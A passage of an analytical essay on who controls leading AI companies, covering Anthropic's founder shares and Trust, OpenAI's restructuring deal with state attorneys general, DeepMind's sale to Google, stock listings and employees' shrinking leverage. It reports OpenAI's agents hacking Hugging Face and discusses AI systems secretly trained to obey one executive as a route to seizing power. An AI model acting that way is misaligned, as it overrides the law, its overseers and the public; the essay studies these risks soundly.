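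In June 2026, before the founders' share became public, Fried argued that letting shareholders remove trustees makes the arrangement more likely to last, because trustees who can lose their positions will push gently and back off when investors object strongly. That is probably true of ordinary disagreements about money. But trustees should not back off when someone attempts to seize power, and by then the founders might have the votes to remove them.

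Anthropic's governance structure is due to change again when most of the founders have left. Their special share will disappear, and the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all of them at once. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks more concerned with good governance than with AI safety. If, within a few years, AI becomes able to help someone seize power, these changes may come too late to matter.

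### Control by one founder

Anthropic's founders have to persuade one another, but Mark Zuckerberg alone controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, and has done so since before its listing in 2012. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but he can outvote them. Meta also resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about child safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The newspaper notes that SpaceX's listing in June similarly concentrated power in Musk.

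Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of Anthropic's legal form, which gave it a public purpose. The company had dropped the status by May 2024, but the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. The public purpose lasted little more than a year because Musk, who controlled the company, no longer wanted it, even though a purpose written into law is supposed to be harder to abandon than a promise in a blog post.

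Founder control can also protect a company's purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's shares with those of the New York Times, where one family has elected most of the directors for decades. That control helped shield the newspaper from investors who might have cut its reporting to raise profits. A family that elects a newspaper's directors can do only limited harm, but the founders of a leading AI company may control something that could replace soldiers and officials, so it matters much more whether their intentions are good.

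### Promises that loosened

Two prominent early promises by AI companies did not last. They are counterexamples to a common argument for acting early, which is that whatever an AI company promises while it is young will become part of how it works.

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. At the time, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still held the majority of votes they had secured when the company went public in 2004.

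In 2023 Anthropic made a trigger commitment, a promise to act in a set way if a stated event occurs. It said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions of the policy had allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent. Anthropic dropped the commitment about two months before the Trust's appointees first made up a majority of the board.

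Anthropic's stated reason for revising its promise is plausible. If one company stops while others continue, the most advanced AI may end up with whoever cares least about safety. But that problem was already clear in 2023, when the company made the promise. By 2026 Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it, because it had far more customers, investors and computing contracts. A commitment to act when a certain event occurs is easiest to make when the event is distant, and the company that made it is most tempted to revise it as the event approaches.

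These cases support the idea that control becomes harder to change while promises weaken, with some exceptions. At Google and Anthropic, the founders' voting power survived or grew while the promises weakened. At xAI, however, a legal commitment gave no more protection than a promise, and at OpenAI the board's legal control gave way in less than a week. A rule lasts longer when somebody who would lose from its removal can block the change. Zuckerberg can block changes to his own voting power, but nobody outside Google had the right to block the removal of its weapons pledge, and the staff who had demanded the pledge had no vote on removing it.

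The sample probably makes promises look weaker than they are, because broken pledges get more press coverage than pledges a company quietly keeps. Promises also have value while they last, because employees and journalists can quote them. A promise that a company can revise is less dangerous than a fixed one if it turns out to be wrong, which is why Collingridge would have been wary of writing an untested safety rule into a charter.

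For the two founders in the earlier example, this suggests protecting their rule about the chief executive's orders from the start. They could require that any change to the rule have the consent of a body whose members the chief executive does not choose, and who cannot take jobs at the company for some years after they leave. If the founders do this on the first day, they pay a lawyer's fee. After several rounds of funding, they would have to explain to investors why they wanted to give up control, and one of them might by then be the chief executive whom the rule restrains.

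On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing as saying that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. If Amodei breaks the promise, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but the Trust could replace the directors it elects, as long as it keeps its seats filled and the founders leave it in place.

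## Restructurings, funding rounds and stock listings

Anthropic's founders gained more control when they rewrote the company's charter for its listing, and no public official had the power to refuse them. When OpenAI tried to restructure a year earlier, it had to accept less than it wanted because it needed two state officials not to object.

Outsiders gain leverage over a company when it needs their agreement by a certain date. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank was leading a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December. An official reviewing the restructuring could therefore cost the company up to $20 billion by extending her review into January, without having to win a court case. Once she agreed, most of that leverage would disappear, unless the terms of the agreement let somebody enforce them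 later.

Several kinds of outsider can refuse a company something it needs:

| Who can refuse | What the company needs from them | What they may lawfully ask for |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | No objection to a change affecting a charity | Terms that protect the charity's purpose, money and control |
| Courts | Dismissal of a lawsuit that threatens the change | Nothing on their own initiative, but if a claimant wins they can award money, remove managers or undo a deal |
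| Investors | New money, and often their votes | Almost anything the company will sign, including board seats and vetoes |
| Main computing partner | Computing power, or release from an earlier contract | Purchase commitments, shares and rights to the technology |
| Securities regulator | Clearance to sell shares to the public | Fuller and more accurate disclosure, but not a different structure |
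| The other side in a takeover | Agreement to the sale | Anything both sides will sign, including limits on how the buyer uses the technology |

Of these parties, only the attorneys general can bargain on behalf of the public. An investor could insist that no AI system may put the chief executive's orders above the law, but that would take bargaining power it could have used to get a lower price.

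### OpenAI's plan to separate from its non-profit

OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to restructure. She later hired outside lawyers and a bank to examine the deal.

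OpenAI (2024) set out a plan on 27 December for a new public benefit corporation to run the business, while the non-profit would hire its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The non-profit would have become a minority shareholder with no special power over the company. Fortune (2024) also expected OpenAI to drop the cap on investors' returns and the rule that kept investors from profiting from AGI if OpenAI ever built it.

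Former staff immediately objected to OpenAI's move to a "public benefit" model. Miles Brundage, its former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the business would leave it free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, was already suing to stop its restructuring when he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets in February 2025. The board refused, but the offer made it harder to argue that the non-profit should give up control for a stake that press reports had valued at about $30 billion. In March a federal judge declined to block the restructuring for the time being but offered Musk an early trial.

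In April a group of former employees asked the court to hear their objections. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, published an open letter asking both attorneys general to intervene. The letter's main argument was that control over AGI was the reason the charity existed, so no sum of money could replace it. A separate coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, also pressed the attorneys general.

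On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI gave a similar account, but Musk's offer had also given its managers a reason to want a non-profit that nobody could outvote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the non-profit, possibly to fend off a hostile bid.

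### What the attorneys general obtained

The two offices negotiated for another five months. OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. The critics had mainly wanted to keep the safeguards in OpenAI's old structure. The table compares those safeguards with the result.

| What critics wanted to keep | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms | Who can enforce it |
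|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Directors could weigh profit against it | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | The non-profit and the attorneys general |
| Control by the non-profit | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release | The non-profit and the attorneys general |
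| A mostly independent board | No requirement | Required, but the company's own board judges who is independent | The attorneys general |
| Non-profit decides what happens to AGI | No | No | Nobody |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Not mentioned | OpenAI must publish the charter containing the promise, but it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation | Unclear |
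| Profits above a cap go to the non-profit | Not mentioned | No cap; the non-profit gets 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more | Nobody |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but worse than the structure it replaced. The non-profit managed the whole business before 2025, but now it has a say mainly over safety, security and the choice of directors.

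The agreement signed by the California Department of Justice (2025) gives the state several ways to monitor OpenAI. The company's executives must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or a cut in its own power to appoint directors, and it must pay for any experts the state hires to study the proposal. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The critics, OpenAI's staff and the public have no right to enforce it.

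The attorney general's right to notice is weaker than a veto. If the non-profit's directors decided to give up their special shares, as the agreement allows, Bonta or his successor would have three weeks to study the decision and, if he thought it went against the charity's purpose, go to court. A later attorney general with different views could also agree to end the arrangement.

The overlap between the two boards, which worries Fried, weakens the terms further. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the non-profit's directors sat on both. If most of them put the company first, Not For Private Gain noted, the non-profit's voting rights would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The rights, which critics had fought for, would then protect management.

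Shareholders can now also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The non-profit can make this difficult with its 26% of the shares. If every share carries one vote and every holder votes, removing a director the non-profit supports would take the votes of about 90% of the other shares. That figure would fall to about 78% if new share sales cut the non-profit's stake to 15%.

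The non-profit's right to extra shares could also affect its judgement. It receives them only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could tempt the safety committee to favour speed.

Under the terms, the safety committee's explicit power is to halt the release of a model. That would not help in Forethought's scenario of a coup through exclusive access, where the company uses its best system privately and never releases it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require precautions, so it might be able to act, but the details of its powers are apparently in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The California agreement does not cover whose orders the AI should follow. The attorneys general could probably have asked for such a rule, since an AI system secretly loyal to one executive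 would hardly benefit all of humanity.

### Musk's lawsuit and the year after the deal

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit, remove Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring. On 18 May, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

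Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk lost because he sued too late. California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had believed Sam Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, but the jury decided that he had known enough to sue by 2021. It never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal, though the judge thought an appeal would be hard because the verdict rested on a question of fact.

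Musk's case against OpenAI is an unusually literal example of a window closing, because he lost his right to sue by waiting. The attorneys general acted sooner and obtained terms from OpenAI. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, since he owned a competitor and OpenAI's lawyers showed that he had once wanted a for-profit company himself.

Even so, the trial revealed information that no regulator had published. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners one year after the deal, lists what the court documents showed about the directors' private interests. It describes a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, about two months after the restructuring, and says Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras at the time. It also puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Ten state attorneys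 general then asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI listed its shares.

OpenAI has met the requirement that critics could check most easily. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects very fast AI progress, to the non-profit's board but not the company's. His appointment brought the number of directors who sit only on the non-profit's board to two out of eleven. Two finance executives who joined in July sit on both boards.

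Other complaints are harder to frame as breaches. The campaigners object that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. They also believe the California agreement requires the non-profit to staff its safety committee properly, but the signed text does not require this. It entitles the non-profit to ask the company for staff and resources, but this helps only if the directors ask.

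In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California and Delaware began investigating. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware had also served one. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a cybersecurity investigation and does not mention the restructuring. The officials kept paying attention to OpenAI after they agreed to the deal, but its terms remain largely untested, and neither state appears to have gone to court over them.

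### Google's purchase of DeepMind

OpenAI's terms at least have an enforcer outside the company. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold itself to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million on a promise that had no outside enforcer. Facebook had also wanted to buy it, which let the founders obtain an ethics board and an understanding that their technology would not go to the military.

The ethics board seems to have had real authority on paper. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that Google and DeepMind had signed an agreement before the sale that put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control. But Google never published the members' names, and later accounts describe only one meeting, in 2015.

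DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to recover some independence. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

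By the time of those talks, the founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debts that year. The founders could resign, but Google would keep the laboratory. They could still have walked away from the sale in January 2014. The promise might have lasted longer if a third party with its own right to sue had also signed it, though Google might then have refused to buy.

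The agreement was also secret. Outsiders did not know who was supposed to attend the ethics board's meetings, so they could not complain that it was not meeting.

### What a stock listing fixes

A listing involves more outsiders than a restructuring, but fewer of them can block it. Anthropic had no charity for an attorney general to protect, so none had the leverage over it that Jennings and Bonta had over OpenAI. The SEC checks whether a prospectus tells investors what they need to know, not whether the company's structure is wise.

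Timing also favoured the company. US rules let a company submit a draft prospectus privately and publish it shortly before it starts selling shares. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it was moving towards a listing, published its prospectus on 26 October, and began trading on 19 November. For nearly five months the structure was still in draft and outsiders could not read it. They then had 24 days to study it, while bankers were already preparing to sell the shares.

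International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of share. The founders hold the single Class F share, and the Trust holds Class T. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners hold most of Class N, which carries almost no votes, and other employees hold Class E, which carries votes on a narrow set of issues.

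These rights are now very hard to change against the founders' wishes, because a change to the charter normally needs a majority vote and they have one. If fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins before the Class F share disappears, so the special vote would last for about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three.

Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

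Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Investors could have refused to buy shares with so little voting power, or demanded a discount. The company raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale to a group of chip and cloud companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors might have paid even more for shares with normal votes, but any discount was too small to make the founders reconsider.

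OpenAI is further behind in going public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed draft IPO paperwork with the SEC, and it made the announcement because it expected the news to leak. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes the company as saying that it had not settled the timing and that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. It had apparently not published a prospectus by the time Anthropic listed. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware in May thought the listing could slip into 2027.

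The California agreement already fixes part of OpenAI's future share structure by requiring the company to get the non-profit's written approval before it gives anyone else's shares a vote in electing directors. But the listing could still settle how far the non-profit's stake shrinks and how much Altman's outside interests may overlap with the company's business. Anyone who wants different terms is more likely to get them before the prospectus appears than after.

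### Whether disclosure gives outsiders a new kind of leverage

A listed company has to publish regular accounts and can face lawsuits over false statements, which helps outsiders modestly. In 2023 critics could not judge how strong Anthropic's Trust was, because the company kept the agreement private. After October 2026 anyone could read who elects which director and what would happen if the founders left.

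The SEC can also delay a listing by asking the company for more detail. A company that wants to sell shares by a certain date has good reason to answer, and the ten attorneys general who wrote about Altman were trying to use that pressure. Other investigators may time their demands the same way, though the timing could be coincidental. Four days after OpenAI announced its draft filing, 42 state attorneys general served it with a subpoena (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The subpoena covered advertising, personal data and effects on users, not control of the company.

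After a listing, the leverage comes mostly from lawsuits. If Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" over safety turned out to have been false when he made it, investors who lost money could sue. Their suit might well fail, since courts tend to treat general statements of good intentions as too vague to mislead anyone. Anthropic also spent about 94 pages of its prospectus describing risks, including that its models might take harmful actions and that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe. Such warnings inform the public, but they also protect the company from complaints that it hid the danger.

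A stock listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets them sue if directors fail to weigh the company's public purpose, but only if the shareholders suing together own 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million. At Anthropic's opening value of about $2 trillion, 2% would cost $40 billion, so the listing made this kind of lawsuit affordable for a charity or a few rich critics. The courts will defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally, but a board that knowingly let one executive build a private army of AI systems might fail even that lenient test.

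Disclosure also makes it harder for one person to act alone. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its accounts, and auditors and outside lawyers have reputations to lose. A secret project that used a lot of money or computing power would be harder to hide from these people, though they are not looking for hidden loyalties in an AI system and would not find them by reading the accounts.

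The SEC is a weak safeguard against a president, who appoints its commissioners. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and voters elected both Jennings and Bonta. Their leverage would therefore be of some use against a power grab from the White House, when a federal regulator's would not.

### Whether the pressure moved control

Pressure on OpenAI preserved the non-profit's power to choose the directors, which it would have lost under the plan of December 2024. The non-profit still ended up with less control than it had before 2025, although the attorneys general limited the loss. They did not bring in new people. Altman stayed, and the boards remained almost identical.

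Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. That failure supports Weissman's conclusion better than the lack of evidence he cited, because it showed that staff and Microsoft could prevent the board from using the legal power it had.

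The terms could still matter if the safety committee wanted to stop a release and the managers refused, which has not happened yet. The committee's chair could then point to a signed agreement, and two attorneys general would have grounds to support him. The directors had no such allies in 2023. But somebody on the committee would have to object first, and a year after the deal, Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, were the only directors without a second duty to investors.

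It is also unclear how much the attorneys general achieved alone. The open letters, Musk's lawsuit, his bid and OpenAI's wish to protect itself from takeover all pushed the company toward dropping the plan in spring 2025, and their effects can't be separated. The strongest sign that official consent mattered is that OpenAI dropped the plan even though its investors still wanted a conventional company and Musk had already failed to get the court to block it.

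### Competition for capital

There is a good argument that none of these terms will last, because companies need so much money. OpenAI had to promise investors a new structure before it could collect all of SoftBank's money. By spring 2026 it had raised another $122 billion and taken on $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with such bills will find it difficult to keep a rule that investors dislike, and if it does keep the rule, they can invest in a rival with fewer rules.

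The clearest loss was the cap on profits, which OpenAI introduced in 2019 to send exceptional gains to the public and removed when it needed more investors. Limits on AGI disappeared in the same way. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its right to be OpenAI's only cloud supplier but kept its rights to confidential research until 2030 or until AGI arrives, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft used that position to obtain business and technology.

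States also compete for companies. The California agreement opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first term is that the headquarters stay there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists that commitment beside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Because OpenAI could move away, Bonta used some of his leverage to keep it in California.

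Anthropic's record listing is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Buyers paid more than the company had asked even though they knew that a trust with no financial interest would elect most of the board. Perhaps limits scare investors only when growth is slow. Or, less comfortingly, investors may not expect the Trust to do anything expensive. Ben & Jerry's independent directors cost Unilever little for twenty years before they made a costly decision.

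Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the money would strengthen the company's resolve to do the right thing. He has a point in the short term. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales added roughly $105 billion, so it could pay the following year's purchase commitments of about $70 billion without having to please any new investor. But those are a small part of its total commitments, so if its revenue stops growing it will need lenders or shareholders again. They could then ask for faster releases or a weaker Trust, and neither change would need an attorney general's approval.

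## Employees' bargaining power and how automation could end it

Investors and officials can put pressure on an AI company when it needs their consent, but its staff can do so at any time, as long as the company can't build its next model without them. Suppose a chief executive asks an engineer to train a hidden loyalty into a model. She can refuse, resign or tell somebody outside the company. Refusing matters if few other people could do the job, and resigning matters if she would take months to replace. She can tell somebody only because the company needed a person to do the work, which is how she learned the secret.

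Automation weakens employees' bargaining power. If 100 researchers quit in protest and the company needs six months to replace them, it loses 600 researcher-months of work. If AI can immediately do three-quarters of their work, the company loses 150, and if AI can do all of it, the company loses none.

Employees' bargaining power may not decline steadily. While AI does the routine work but can't yet judge which experiments are worth running, the few people who can judge become more valuable, because the rest of the work depends on their decisions. Fifty such people could stop a company that used to need a thousand employees. But it is also much easier for a chief executive to choose fifty people for their loyalty, or pay them enough to keep quiet, than to do the same with a thousand.

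### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff won the best-known protest of this kind. In 2018, nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to immediately cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to adopt a policy against future military work. About a dozen resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of them, quoted in Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018), said they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, which was a serious threat to a company competing for scarce AI researchers.

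In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published the list of forbidden uses, including weapons, that it deleted six years and eight months later. The concession cost Google fairly little, since press reports put the contract's value at about $9 million, though managers had hoped for much more. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed who did the work but did not stop it.

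In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later reached about 1,000, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Management kept the contract and replied that it "proudly" worked with the military. The signatories were roughly one in 190 employees of Google's parent company, which had about 190,000 at the end of 2025. In early 2018, when it had about 85,000, roughly one in twenty had signed a letter protesting military work.

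Current and former employees gave Beatrice Nolan several reasons for the difference. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said Google had learned from the protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs across the industry had also weakened employees' bargaining power. Google never clearly told employees about the contract, so some didn't know about it. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

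Automation explains only part of this decline. But Laura Nolan also thought that companies wanted to move money into AI because they believed it might replace engineers. If she is right, staff can lose bargaining power as soon as managers expect to replace them, even if the technology can't yet do their work.

Protests still have some effect. When OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal earlier in 2026, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI had also signed a joint letter urging their companies to resist military pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A joint letter makes sense when each company can say that its rivals have already agreed, but neither company refused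 the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project's forecasts, had refused to sign and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and had not known about them. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise, and it seems to have kept to this. The damage to its reputation among researchers it wanted to hire outweighed the terms' benefit to the company.

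In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
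- not punish people who go public after other channels fail

They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

The change at OpenAI removed a penalty for former employees but did not settle what current employees may tell outsiders. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the investigation.

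Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for speaking out about safety. They deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, which is equally damaging whether or not the dismissals were justified.

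In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would have said so in any case, and that the real test will be the rules it writes.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

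On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

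The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A copy of that day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. By that evening, about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

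Instead of bargaining with their employers, the staff who signed joined their managers in asking a third party for help, which is much easier than asking a company to give up a contract. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman needed little persuading either. After the Hugging Face attack, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The broad wording also let people sign who, The Decoder found, did not agree with one another.

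The statement probably had some influence. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, resigned after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He publicly warned that some of his colleagues thought AI might wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon afterwards. Anthropic then gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, and OpenAI began to let some outside evaluators in. The attack would have alarmed people even without the statement, so the statement's effect is hard to isolate.

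Around the start of December, only a few months after the commitments, Amodei set out a five-part plan for legislation, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. President Trump had not backed a slowdown, so the request to the government had achieved much less than the appeal to the companies.

### How much of the research AI already does

The best-known figures on automated AI research come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. It reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own systems in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that this is a share of code, not of staff. People still decided what Claude should write.

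Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. None of the work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

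Research has not yet sped up in proportion to these numbers. Anthropic found in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace compared with working without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later figures are consistent with this. They imply that AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, though METR's full range for the overall speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026).

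In late 2026 the company that had published the most about automating its research still needed its researchers. That could change quickly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that an earlier Anthropic report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Faster research would also bring full automation sooner, leaving staff less time to bargain than today's figures suggest. No company publishes an estimate of how much losing a tenth of its researchers would slow it down, though such an estimate would help.

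### What staff could secure while they are scarce

Any safeguard that depends on employees threatening to leave will stop working once the company no longer needs them. To have a lasting effect, employees would have to use their bargaining power now to win safeguards that someone else can enforce later.

A California whistleblower law in force since January 2026 protects employees whose job is to handle serious AI safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law defines catastrophe mainly by deaths and financial damage from events such as an AI-assisted weapons attack, so it might not cover a model that secretly obeys one executive but has harmed nobody yet. It also does not protect someone who tells a journalist or an outside researcher about such a model.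 Staff could press for a wider definition, but the law would still not help if no employee saw what the AI systems were building.

Rights to information would help with this, so staff could ask that an outside auditor always have access to a model's training data, the rules on whose orders it follows, and records of how the company uses its computers. METR's access at Anthropic is a start, but the company excludes model designs, and METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Access guaranteed by a contract that a regulator can enforce would be harder to withdraw than access a company grants voluntarily.

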